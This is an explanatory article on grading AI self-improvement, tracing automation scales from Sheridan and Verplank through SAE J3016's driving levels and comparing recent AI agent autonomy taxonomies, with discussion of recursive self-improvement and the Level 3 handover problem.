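# Levels of AI self-improvement and the driving-automation scale behind them

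## Background: automation scales and self-improving AI

Levels of self-improvement rank AI systems by how much of the work of improving AI they do and how much people still do. At the lowest level, engineers find a weakness, choose a change, make it, test it and decide whether to keep it. At the highest, the system does all of this itself. Many such scales are modeled on SAE J3016, in which SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the vehicle industry, sorts driving automation into six levels. One scale for self-improvement has five levels, from lowest to highest: manual, assisted, programmatic, bounded and general.

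### What a level scale does

A person and a machine can share a job in many ways. In contract translation, the software may draft while a lawyer corrects every line, the lawyer may draft while the software checks for slips, or the software may translate and send the text while the lawyer reads one contract in fifty. A level scale groups these arrangements into a few named classes, so that an engineer and a regulator can use the same word for the same arrangement. SAE International introduced J3016 in the leaflet *Automated Driving* (2014) as a common vocabulary for technical and policy work. Grouping arrangements this way loses detail. A lawyer who reads one contract in fifty and a lawyer who reads one in five probably fall into the same class, though the difference might matter a good deal to a client.

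Scales usually number their classes, and readers are often tempted to do arithmetic with the numbers. Which arithmetic makes sense depends on the kind of scale. Bus route numbers are nominal, so they show only whether two routes are the same. Finishing places in a race are ordered, but the gap between first and second may be a tenth of a second or a minute, so an average of places has no fixed meaning. Weight in kilograms is a measured quantity with equal units and a zero that means no weight, so differences, averages and ratios of weights all make sense.

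Levels of automation are at best ranks, so an average of them may not be meaningful. For example, a laboratory with five projects at level 1 and five at level 5 has an average level of 3, although none of its projects is at level 3. The laboratory can still say that half of its projects are at level 4 or above, because that relies only on the order of the levels.

The designer of a scale must also justify the order of its levels. Suppose that in one laboratory AI chooses which changes to try and people test them, while in another people choose the changes and AI tests them. This description doesn't establish which arrangement should rank higher. A designer who numbers them 2 and 3 has decided which duty counts for more, and readers may never notice that decision.

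### From undersea manipulators to cars

The line of work that leads to J3016 starts with *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, in which Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms. They treated the degree of automation as one of the things a designer can vary, along with the link between sensors and controls and the demands of the task, such as searching for an object or recovering it. The ten levels that engineers trace to this report grade only decision-making. At level 1, the person does everything without the computer's help. At level 2, the computer offers a full set of alternatives, and the person picks one. At level 10, the computer decides everything. The levels in between combine human and computer decision-making in different proportions.

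Sheridan later helped replace that single number with four, one for each stage of a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, assign separate levels of automation to acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out.

To take an example with invented figures, a collision-warning system for air traffic control might gather radar tracks and predict flight paths with almost no human help, while a controller picks the instruction and a pilot follows it. Its profile might be (9, 9, 2, 1). Another machine, which receives every fact from a person and then decides and acts by itself, might have the profile (1, 2, 9, 9). Both profiles average 5.25, but few people would call the two machines equally automated. One profile clearly ranks above another only if it is at least as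 high at every stage and higher at one or more, so neither of these clearly ranks above the other. Ten levels at each of four stages give 10,000 possible profiles, and many pairs of them have no natural order.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They did not assume that more automation is better, since it changes what the human operator does and can add coordination work. NASA engineers later took a similar view. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) describes how Proud and colleagues built a tool to find the level of automation that best balances cost, safety and efficiency for a flight management system.

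The same survey includes a six-level scale for spacecraft, by LaVallee and colleagues, that illustrates the problem with using a single scale. Its fourth level is intelligent reasoning on the ground with autonomous control, and its fifth is intelligent reasoning on board. Moving from the third level to the fourth changes who has control, while moving from the fourth to the fifth changes where the computer is.

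SAE International issued the first version of J3016 in January 2014. *SAE defines six levels of driving automation* (Smith, 2014), a note by a legal scholar on the drafting committee, describes it as a 12-page information report with levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The committee returned to rating automation with a single number but kept part of the stage-by-stage approach, because the levels differ in which parts of the driving the human does and which the machine does.

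### Automation, autonomy and capability

Writers on these scales often use "automation" and "autonomy" interchangeably. SAE uses "driving automation" in its title, while Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues call the same six classes levels of vehicle autonomy. Treating the terms as synonyms may do little harm when discussing cars, but it hides an important distinction when discussing AI systems. Both terms also need to be distinguished from capability.

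A language model might find and repair faults in large programs better than most engineers do, but have to ask a person before it opens a file, changes a line or runs a test. Capability is what a system can do when people allow and equip it to act, and this model's capability is high. Autonomy is how far a system acts without human involvement, and this model has almost none. Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines, and most of the work here has been transferred, since the engineer who used to look for faults now reads and approves requests. Removing the approval step would greatly increase the model's autonomy without changing its capability.

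Software can be more capable than its users at a task and still have little autonomy. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, gives the example of grammar checkers, which are often better at grammar than their users. Mirsky places them near the bottom of a scale of autonomy, at "support", because the user has the last word on each correction, but also notes that many checkers now correct errors without asking first. This raises the question of whether a right to undo a change afterwards is worth as much as a right to refuse it beforehand. The same question applies to AI systems that edit their own code.

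A factory robot arm, another of Mirsky's examples, is at the opposite corner. It repeats a fixed sequence of motions without an operator, and it continues even if the part it should be assembling is missing. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues would call the arm automated but not autonomous, because engineers set the entire sequence when they wrote the program and the arm cannot alter it.

NASA defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control, a definition that Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues also give. Taken literally, the word "ability" makes the fault-finding model autonomous already, even though it must ask permission, because it could do the job alone if its owner let it. An evaluator can test in a laboratory what a system is able to do alone, but learning what it actually does alone requires looking at how a company runs it,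 which can change from one week to the next.

### Self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

Self-improvement is a change an AI system makes that leaves it, or its successor, better at some task. The definition includes successors because developers release language models in versions, and a model that writes training code usually helps the next version more than it helps itself. In recursive self-improvement, the change must also increase the ability to make further improvements, so that cycles can build on one another. A model that tunes itself to answer medical questions more accurately has improved itself, but it may be no better at tuning. If it becomes better at designing experiments on AI models, it can use that skill in the next round of improvement.

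*Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), an account of the current debate in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, traces the argument behind self-improving AI to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 considered what would follow if a machine became good enough at designing machines to speed up its own development. Good started from an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

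The step from better designers to an explosion is the weak one, because nothing in the argument establishes the size of each gain. If one round adds 10 points on some test, the next 5 and the next 2.5, the total never reaches 20 however long the loop runs. If each round adds more than the last, growth continues until something outside the loop stops it. Both cases are recursive, but only the second should be called an explosion. Expert opinion leans towards taking the possibility seriously. Semafor, in *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), reports a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, though the group is small and "could" is a weak claim. Estimates of the size of the effect vary widely. Transformer, in *When AI starts writing itself*, cites research based on interviews with AI researchers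 which estimates that progress could speed up by a factor of two to 20. It also cites a suggestion by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit, that capabilities might increase a thousandfold in a year.

Part of the disagreement is about the work that AI cannot yet take over. The Hindustan Times article *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. Tasks like this can hold back the whole process. If AI did nine-tenths of the work of building a model instantly, and people did the remaining tenth one step after another at their old pace, development would be only ten times faster. Automating the last human task would remove that limit, but computing power and the time that experiments take would still constrain development.

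That ceiling is a good reason to watch for the point at which people are no longer needed, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, describes recursive self-improvement in those terms. Its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI systems, and gives recursive self-improvement as the common name for the full automation of that process, with no need for human intervention. The institute adds that nobody can be sure how far or how fast this will go, and that there are reasons for progress to slow down as well as to speed up.

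This definition is based on autonomy rather than compounding gains. OpenAI used the compounding sense in the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's document on the risks of its models, when it warned of an AI that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements" (quoted in Transformer). Autonomy and compounding gains can each occur without the other. Researchers might approve every step and still find that each generation of models makes them faster at building the next, so that gains compound with people in the loop. A laboratory could also remove people from the loop entirely and find that improvement stalls after three rounds.

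Companies have not settled on either sense. Some count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others count only fully autonomous improvement, according to Mint's article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Mint that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The two statements are compatible because recursive self-improvement has gone on for years by the loosest definition, though no known system had reached it by the institute's definition by October 2026.

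Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, rejects the talk of imminent recursion more bluntly. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* he points out that programs have improved themselves for decades through evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning, which both refine a system's performance in response to feedback. Real recursion, in his view, would require a system to improve its own training and hardware and to test itself exhaustively in the real world. He is right about the history, which is a reason to grade self-improvement by degrees, since a yes-or-no classification would group a decades-old search program with a machine that designs its successor. His hardware requirement seems too strong as a definition, because better algorithms could sustain self-improvement for some time on existing chips, though the two sides dispute how long.

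Governments and laboratories want a way to grade AI self-improvement now because the prospect looks nearer. The AI Security Institute wrote in a letter to the British prime minister that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Rules have also begun to appear. For example, Ta Nea reports that Anthropic has decided to wait two weeks before it uses any new advanced model to build successors. Yet Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of the laboratories' research AI does. An agreed grade would give companies a common measure to report and regulators a threshold at which rules could start to apply.

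## How SAE J3016 divides driving automation

A driving feature's level under SAE J3016 depends on who does each part of the driving while the feature is on, and on who takes over when it cannot continue. The current text is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), written with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A standards shop still listed this April 2021 edition as the latest in March 2026. ISO publishes the same text under its own number as ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which the British Standards Institution listed as current but under review in September 2026. A project to replace it with a new ISO/SAE specification has been under way since August 2023, so some of the definitions below may change.

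### The driving task and its limits

SAE International calls the real-time work of driving the dynamic driving task and divides it into six parts:

- steering;
- speeding up and slowing down;
- watching the road, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response;
- carrying out that response;
- planning manoeuvres, such as overtaking;
- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

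SAE J3016 groups watching the surroundings and responding to them under one term, object and event detection and response, because the levels depend on who does both. The driving task excludes what a driver decides outside the moment-to-moment driving: whether to travel, when, where and by what route. A robotaxi company may well automate those choices too, but doing so doesn't raise its cars' level. The scale therefore doesn't record who picks the goal. This omission matters little for cars, because passengers usually know where they want to go.

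A feature counts as driving automation only if it performs its part of the driving task on a sustained basis, meaning both during and between events on the road. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify because it steps in only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. Ordinary cruise control does not qualify either, because it holds a set speed without reacting to a slower car ahead. A car with only these two features is at Level 0. Adaptive cruise control qualifies because it adjusts speed to keep a gap to the car in front.

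Fallback is the response when a failure stops the system from doing its part, or when the car is about to leave the conditions the feature was designed for. A person who performs the fallback can keep driving. For example, if a traffic-jam feature meets a crash scene it cannot handle and prompts the person to take over, the person can steer around the wreck and continue the trip. A system that performs the fallback has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. Often that means pulling onto the shoulder with the hazard lights flashing, though stopping in the lane can qualify. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available, so a car stopped in the breakdown lane of a motorway is still in some danger.

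The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a feature is supposed to work. These can include road type, weather, light, speed, geography and lane markings. One of the drafters' examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Each feature has a single domain, which can combine many conditions, and works as designed only while all of them hold.

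### The questions that place a feature

A feature that controls neither steering nor speed on a sustained basis is at Level 0, and one that controls only one of the two is at Level 1. A feature that controls both is at Level 2 unless it also does all the watching and responding, and so performs the whole driving task. In that case, its level depends on who performs the fallback. If the feature relies on a person for this, even some of the time, it is at Level 3. A feature that always manages the fallback itself is at Level 4 if its domain is limited and at Level 5 if it isn't.

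| Level and name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain | Person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver |
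| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited | Fallback-ready user |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited | Passenger |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | Passenger |

The entries for watching and responding at Levels 1 and 2 are slightly simplified. A system that keeps a car in its lane has to detect the lane, so it does a little of the watching. But it cannot recognise or respond to some events, and the driver has to handle all of those.

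The last column depends on the distinction between supervising and being receptive. A Level 2 driver supervises by watching both the road and the driving feature, and corrects the feature without waiting for an alert. A fallback-ready user at Level 3 does not have to watch either, but must be able to notice and act on a request to intervene or an obvious breakdown, such as a burst tyre. SAE J3016 compares this to noticing a ringing telephone without having monitored it. A passenger at Level 4 or 5 does not have to supervise or be receptive.

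Down the table, each job moves from the person to the system and never moves back. Each level keeps everything that the level below has automated, so the six levels always fall into one order. J3016 can therefore use a single number, where the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues needed a profile with a level for each stage.

The domain fits this pattern badly, as SAE International admits. The conditions in which a feature works are independent of the role it plays, but SAE J3016 combines them in one scale "for simplicity". An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 therefore needs both its level and its domain, which SAE together calls a usage specification. Driverless airport shuttles have been at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep everything else out. A Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic in bad weather is much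 harder to build. A feature that could drive on every road in the country, but sometimes needed a person for the fallback, would be at the same Level 3 as one that works only in slow motorway traffic.

"Unlimited" at Level 5 means that the system has to manage any road conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage, so it may stop and wait out a white-out snowstorm. A system that can handle every road in the United States may still be at Level 5 even if its maker keeps it out of Canada for legal or business reasons.

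*SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (SAE International, 2021) lists clearer wording on the line between Levels 3 and 4 first among the changes in the 2021 revision, which suggests that this line gave readers the most trouble. A feature that can pull over by itself when there is a clear shoulder, but needs a person when there isn't one, is at Level 3. The standard forbids calling it a "partial" Level 4. It also rules out fractions such as 2.5, because they would make it unclear who is responsible for the fallback.

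The same rule applies when nobody is in the driver's seat. Suppose a driverless taxi stops for a large object in its lane. A worker in a control room looks through its cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the taxi to proceed. The taxi is at Level 4 because it does all the driving and could have stayed safely where it was. If the worker had to steer it to safety whenever something broke, the feature would be at Level 3, even with the driver's seat empty. The 2021 edition calls the first kind of help "remote assistance" and the second "remote driving".

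### One car, three features

A car might have a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. Its owner drives to the motorway herself, at Level 0. There she switches on the assistant, which steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead while she watches both the road and the assistant. When traffic thickens, she switches to the traffic-jam feature and can read a report, provided she remains able to take the wheel. When the jam clears, the feature reaches the edge of its domain and prompts her to drive. At the office she gets out and sends the car to park. If a sensor fails on the way, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop, because nobody is standing by to do it.

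A level applies to a feature while that feature is on, so the car as a whole has no single level. It has been at four levels in one morning, even though all its features probably run on the same cameras and computers.

Suppose instead that the owner falls asleep in the jam. She can no longer respond, but the traffic-jam feature stays at Level 3 and she is still the fallback-ready user under the standard. The level describes the roles the maker designed the feature around and the instructions the maker gave, so it doesn't change when a person neglects her role or the machine falls short. For example, a Level 5 feature stays at Level 5 even if it meets a road it can't handle.

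SAE International says that levels are assigned rather than measured. No test or set of tests can establish a feature's level conclusively, so the manufacturer assigns it based on what it knows of the design, development and testing. For example, a Level 3 feature and a Level 4 feature could drive identically for a thousand hours and differ only in what would happen in a failure that never occurred in that time.

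Because SAE J3016 assigns levels by design intent, outsiders depend on the manufacturer's word. They can check the owner's manual, since telling the user to stay ready to drive contradicts a claim to Level 4. They can also catch a feature that leaves its user without a safe stop. But the standard doesn't specify how many such failures would make a feature a mislabeled Level 3 design rather than a Level 4 design that performs badly. Relying on design intent would be harder to defend in a scale of self-improving AI, because developers often discover what a system does only after building it.

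### Why the standard avoids "autonomous"

SAE J3016 lists "autonomous" among the terms that people should stop using for driving automation. Robotics researchers long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but its use then broadened until it meant little more than "automated". Some people now use it only for Level 5, others use it for every level, and some American states have defined it to cover roughly Level 3 and above.

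SAE International has two further objections to the word "autonomous". First, it hides a vehicle's dependence on outside data or instructions, and "cooperative" would describe such a vehicle better. Second, autonomy in law means self-government, which no driving system has, since even the most advanced one follows its algorithms and its users' commands. The second objection is weaker, because engineers often borrow legal terms without much harm, and nobody thinks a car with an autonomous mode governs itself. The first is useful because buyers would want to know if a car cannot drive without a live map connection.

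The same list includes "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic". It also includes any phrase that describes the vehicle as automated, such as "automated vehicle", because the levels classify the driving, not the vehicle.

J3016 also states that it is descriptive, not normative. It sets no requirements, and its use is voluntary. A feature that sometimes needs a remote person to perform the fallback does not meet the definition of Level 4, but that does not make it "non-compliant" or "unsafe". A feature's level does not indicate how good it is.

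This works well for five of the six levels. Level 3 is awkward because its definition includes an expectation that the fallback-ready user "will respond appropriately", and no choice of definitions can settle whether people are able to do so.

### Which levels are on the road in 2026

Carmakers sell Level 1 and Level 2 features in ordinary cars. Level 3 has reached the market in a small way. The usual example is Drive Pilot from Mercedes-Benz, which The Autopian's *Level 3 Autonomy Is Confusing Garbage* discussed when it was about to arrive in the United States. Level 4 taxis carry passengers in a number of cities, and Waymo was running Level 4 minivans on public roads in Arizona years before 2026. Safe Self Drive's *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Driving Explained (2026 Edition)* (2026) describes Level 4 taxis as spreading while Level 3 stalls among consumers, but its verdict on Level 3 shouldn't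 carry much weight because it is an unsigned blog post.

Nobody operates a Level 5 vehicle. According to Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe in *Technology and Society*, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2018 that he was not sure the industry would ever reach Level 5. If their article and the blog are both right, the industry has deployed Level 4 more widely than Level 3, which suggests that the level numbers don't measure difficulty.

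### The handover problem at Level 3

The likely reason is the handover from system to user. A Level 3 system lets its user stop watching the road, then requests that she take over at a moment the system determines. Under J3016, it must be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, and must issue the request early enough for her to respond appropriately. The standard gives no more exact figure.

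At 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers 167 metres in five seconds and 333 metres in ten. Within that distance, the user has to notice the request, work out what is happening on a road she hasn't been watching, decide what to do, and do it. She can fail at any of these steps, or respond in time but drive badly. Lower speeds help a good deal, since a car at 60 kilometres an hour covers only 167 metres in ten seconds. This is one reason a traffic jam is a sensible place to start with Level 3.

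Even skilled operators can perform badly when automation suddenly hands them control in the middle of a problem. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot who took over at times overcorrected, the aircraft stalled, and the crew did not recover it. They were professionals with training that few motorists will ever match. A single accident can't show how often drivers would fail, and flying an airliner at 35,000 feet is different from driving a car in a queue.

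Human-factors researchers have turned the difficulty into a calculation about what the system should do after it has made its request. Let *p* be the probability that the user takes over in time, *a* the benefit when she does, *b* the benefit when the system itself brings the car to a safe stop, and *c* the cost when neither of them is in control. One design asks the user to take over and switches off when the time runs out, whether or not she has responded. Its expected value is

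*ap* − *c*(1 − *p*).

Another design makes the same request but keeps control until it detects that she is driving, and otherwise does its best to stop safely. Its expected value is

*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*).

The second exceeds the first by (*b* + *c*)(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever there is any chance that the user fails to respond. With invented figures of *p* = 0.95, *a* = 1, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 50, the design that switches off scores −1.55 and the design that keeps control scores 0.99. A third design gives the user a veto button to refuse the request. If 5 users in every hundred would have done nothing, and 3 of them press the button instead, the score is about −0.03. That is much better than switching off without a veto, but still worse than keeping control until somebody is driving.

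Braking gently along with the request buys time and may alert the user, but its benefit depends on the design. For the design that switches off, anything that raises *p* helps. For the design that keeps control, the gain is (*a* − *b*) times the rise in *p*, so encouraging more people to grab the wheel makes the outcome worse if the system handles the emergency better than they do.

The conclusion is convincing, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the system can do something useful after the user fails to respond. If the fault that prompted the request has also badly damaged the steering or the brakes, *b* may be close to zero or even negative. Keeping control is still better than switching off as long as a bad attempt at stopping is better than none, which seems right in most cases.

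The researchers concluded that Level 3, as defined in the 2016 edition, was not a reasonable target for development. They proposed either requiring a Level 3 system to continue when its user does not respond, or adding a level between 3 and 4. The 2021 edition partly addresses this by clarifying that a Level 4 motorway feature may alert its user that the motorway is ending, then pull over if the user is asleep. A system that alerts its user first but can always reach safety without help therefore already fits Level 4. For Level 3, the 2021 edition describes a "failure mitigation strategy", in which the vehicle stops in its lane after the user has ignored a request for too long.

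But the strategy is optional, and J3016 treats it as a vehicle function outside the taxonomy, so a Level 3 feature that tries hard to stop safely has the same level as one that just switches off. The critics are right on this point, and a buyer would care about that difference more than almost anything else on the label. Level 3 is also an unstable goal for engineers, because a manufacturer that improves a Level 3 feature until it can always reach a minimal risk condition has by definition built a Level 4 feature. Even the best possible Level 3 feature therefore leaves someone exposed in some situations.

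### Do the numbers suggest a ladder?

Stayton and Stilgoe, two social researchers who interviewed developers of self-driving vehicles, object to the scale as a whole. They argue that numbering the levels from 0 to 5 implies that progress means more autonomy and that Level 5 is the goal. In their view, the scale draws attention to sensors and computing power and away from roads, maps and connections between vehicles, which may do as much to make automation work. They also think it suits developers, who can announce a level without saying where or in what conditions they have reached it. Their best example is that Waymo's minivans in Arizona and the low-speed shuttles at Heathrow Airport, which run on dedicated tracks away from other traffic, are both Level 4 despite having little else in common.

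They would rather start from operating conditions. Railways have successfully used a scale with four numbered grades of automation, and London's Victoria line has run automatically since 1968. They attribute this success to tight control of the surroundings, since a train has its track to itself. J3016 puts all such conditions into the operational design domain, which it defines only in general terms.

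The levels are ordered by how much of the driving the system has taken over, although the drafters reply that they are "nominal, rather than ordinal", so that Level 4 is no better than Level 2, no more sophisticated and not bound to come later. Nominal labels can be swapped without loss, but swapping Levels 2 and 4 in the table would destroy the pattern in which jobs pass from person to system. SAE International itself writes elsewhere in the document of "a step-wise progression through the levels". The drafters are right that the order does not track merit or technical difficulty, as the airport shuttle shows. Stayton and Stilgoe point out that readers will go on assuming it does, because that is how people read numbers.

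A second complaint concerns prototypes. Companies often test their Level 4 designs with a safety driver in the seat, and Stayton and Stilgoe argue that such a vehicle is in practice at Level 3 at most, with all the hazards of boredom and late handovers. The 2021 edition rejects that reading outright and classifies the design as Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it. This settles the classification but not the safety concern, because a pedestrian who meets the prototype is relying on the test driver, whose work is much closer to a Level 2 driver's than to a passenger's. Judging how safe the test is requires knowing what the test driver does, which the level does not specify.

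Defenders of J3016 point out that it replaced scales that did not match. Before 2014, the German highway research institute and the American road safety regulator each had their own scale, and "full automation" meant different things in each. In *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, Eley, King and colleagues (2024) credit the standard with giving engineers common terms and then expanding as the field learned, first to cover human roles and later to cover fleet operations and remote assistance. This is a fair account of the changes between editions. It answers the criticism that the scale ignores people better than the criticism that its numbers mislead them, because longer definitions don't help car buyers who will never read the standard.

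Auto Innovators (2022), an association of carmakers, wrote to SAE about "persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers" over the difference between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5, especially over what the person in the driver's seat is responsible for. The association welcomed SAE's efforts to clear this up and asked it to do more.

One remedy is to drop the numbers and tell drivers what they have to do. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, describes systems by whether drivers must keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, used surveys to compare a new set of consumer terms with the six levels and found only a mixed benefit. With either set, people were best at telling the two extremes apart. The paper therefore suggests reducing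 the scale to two words for the public, "driving" and "riding".

The words "driving" and "riding" fit most of the table. At Levels 0 to 2 the person in the driver's seat is driving, and at Levels 4 and 5 she is riding. At Level 3 she is riding until the system asks her to drive, which is roughly the handover problem. A carmaker that had to label a Level 3 feature with one of the two words would do best to choose "driving", because a user who wrongly believes she is only riding may be asleep when the request comes.

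## What AI taxonomies took from the driving levels

J3016 divides a fixed job between a person and a machine, with a rule for who takes over when the machine cannot continue and a stated domain in which the machine should work. AI researchers who borrow its levels need a counterpart for each of these three elements, but most supply only one or two.

Most of the new scales grade agents, AI systems that take actions, such as browsing websites or running code, as well as answering questions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels to agents of every kind. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) grades tools that write software. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) grades systems that manage, clean and analyse data, and *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026)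 covers all the software a large company runs on. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) cites no SAE document, but its scale is closer to J3016 than some scales that cite it.

| Scale | In place of the driving task | In place of the fallback | In place of the operational design domain | Main loss or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016, 0 to 5 | (Six parts of real-time driving) | (Driver, then fallback-ready user, then system) | (Road, weather, speed and so on) | |
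| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, A.0 to A.5 | "Tasks" in general | The person the agent works for, even at A.4 | "Certain circumstances", at A.4 only | No duty on the system to reach safety by itself |
| Feng and colleagues, L1 to L5 | Planning and carrying out a request | User at L1 to L4, agent at L5 | None, since the environment is separate from the level | The domain |
| Zhu and colleagues, L0 to L5 | Designing and running a data pipeline | None; supervision and accountability instead | None; L3 requires broad coverage of data work | The person who is on call but not watching |
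| Hassan and colleagues, 0 to 5 | Turning an intention into code | None | A technical field, at Level 4 | The person's role |
| Goujon, 0 to 4 | Detecting problems, deciding and acting | Return to an earlier stable state | The area in which a company policy is valid | Level 5 |

### The job being divided

The six parts of the driving task stay the same at every level of J3016, and only who performs them changes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace them with tasks in general. At A.0 the system can act only as its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates. At A.1 it can do a single task by itself, at A.2 a range of tasks, at A.3 most tasks, at A.4 all tasks in certain circumstances, and at A.5 all tasks without oversight.

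Whether an agent does most of the tasks depends on how one counts them. Suppose an agent searches for flights, compares them and picks one, and its user pays. If these count as four tasks, the agent does three and belongs at A.3. If searching and comparing count as one task, and paying counts as three (choosing a card, entering its details and confirming), the agent does two of five and belongs at A.2.

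Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of real systems have a similar problem. They put AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, at A.3, which they define as relying on the principal for critical decisions. But AlphaGo chooses every move itself. People only start and end the game, deal with technical faults and handle the tournament rules. Under J3016, starting a game would be like deciding to take a trip, so it wouldn't count. Dealing with a fault would count as fallback, which would also put AlphaGo at Level 3, though for a different reason.

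In Hassan and colleagues' levels for software engineering, each step up gives the tool a bigger job rather than a larger share of the same job. At Level 1, the tool predicts the next few characters as a programmer types. At Level 2, it writes a block of code from a description. At Level 3, it takes a technical goal, such as adding a store of recent results to speed up a program, and plans all the changes needed. At Level 4, it takes a standing mandate, such as keeping a payment service reliable, and works out the goals itself.

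Hassan and colleagues define autonomy as the capacity to form goals, and "agency" as the capacity to carry out a plan towards a given goal. J3016 leaves out the choice of goal. That omission is harder to defend for an AI system with a mandate as wide as "keep this service reliable", because much of the risk lies in what the system decides the mandate requires, so Hassan and colleagues have good reason to include goals. But their scale therefore measures the breadth of the assignment rather than the amount of supervision, and a narrow assignment can also go unsupervised.

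Zhu and colleagues divide the job more carefully, at least in the lower half of their scale, by separating the design of a pipeline (the series of steps that data goes through) from running it. At L0 a person does both. At L1 the system answers questions, but the person still does the work on the data. At L2 the person designs the pipeline and the agent runs its steps, using tools and reacting to errors. At L3 the agent does both under supervision. If a manager asked such an agent why customers were leaving, it would find the relevant tables, clean them, choose a method and run the analysis. Up to this point the scale is very similar to J3016, because the same work passes from person to machine piece by piece.

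In the formulas Zhu and colleagues give for each level, the task is an input from L0 to L3. At L4 the agent discovers the task, and at L5 it also invents a new method for it. Nobody does either of these at L0, so they are additions to the original job, not parts of it that a person has handed over.

### Who takes over

Fallback separates Level 3 from Level 4 in J3016, and it is the element most often missing from AI scales. At A.4 in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the system does everything in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold. A car that needed a person whenever it left its domain would be at Level 3. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own summary of Level 4 driving, the driver never needs to intervene, so this condition was lost in the adaptation.

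The difference would matter to a company whose agent looks after its servers overnight. If the agent meets a fault outside its usual circumstances, A.4 requires only that somebody has oversight, not that the agent leave the servers in a safe state until that person responds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Waymo's cars at A.4, noting that the cars may request human help in unusual cases. The cars are also at Level 4 under J3016, because they can stay safely where they are until help comes, which A.4 doesn't require.

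The data-agent scale has a different gap, because it has no level for an agent that works unsupervised on a task someone gave it. A person supervises at L3, which Zhu and colleagues call "conditional autonomy" after J3016's Level 3, though in J3016 the driver supervises at Level 2 and the user of a Level 3 car doesn't have to. At L4 supervision ends, but the agent also starts finding its own tasks. An analyst who sets an agent to work on customer losses and then goes home for the night is therefore using a system that fits neither level. This is probably among the most common ways to use an agent.

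Zhu and colleagues also grade data agents partly by accountability, and describe people at L4 as delegating full responsibility. J3016 assigns the fallback to a system as a task to perform, which doesn't make the system responsible for the result. A data agent cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, so a company that gave it full responsibility would in practice keep the responsibility or leave it with nobody.

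Hassan and colleagues print the matching SAE level beside each of their own, including Level 3, where the driver must be ready to intervene. They don't give anyone that role in their software levels. They do propose a formal way for agents to request human expertise, but it isn't part of the scale. Someone still has to check the code, because they cite a finding that 29.6% of apparently correct fixes on a well-known programming benchmark were wrong or broke something else when researchers retested them. Newer tools may do better. The parallels are loose in other places too. Their example of SAE Level 1 is cruise control, but only the adaptive kind qualifies.

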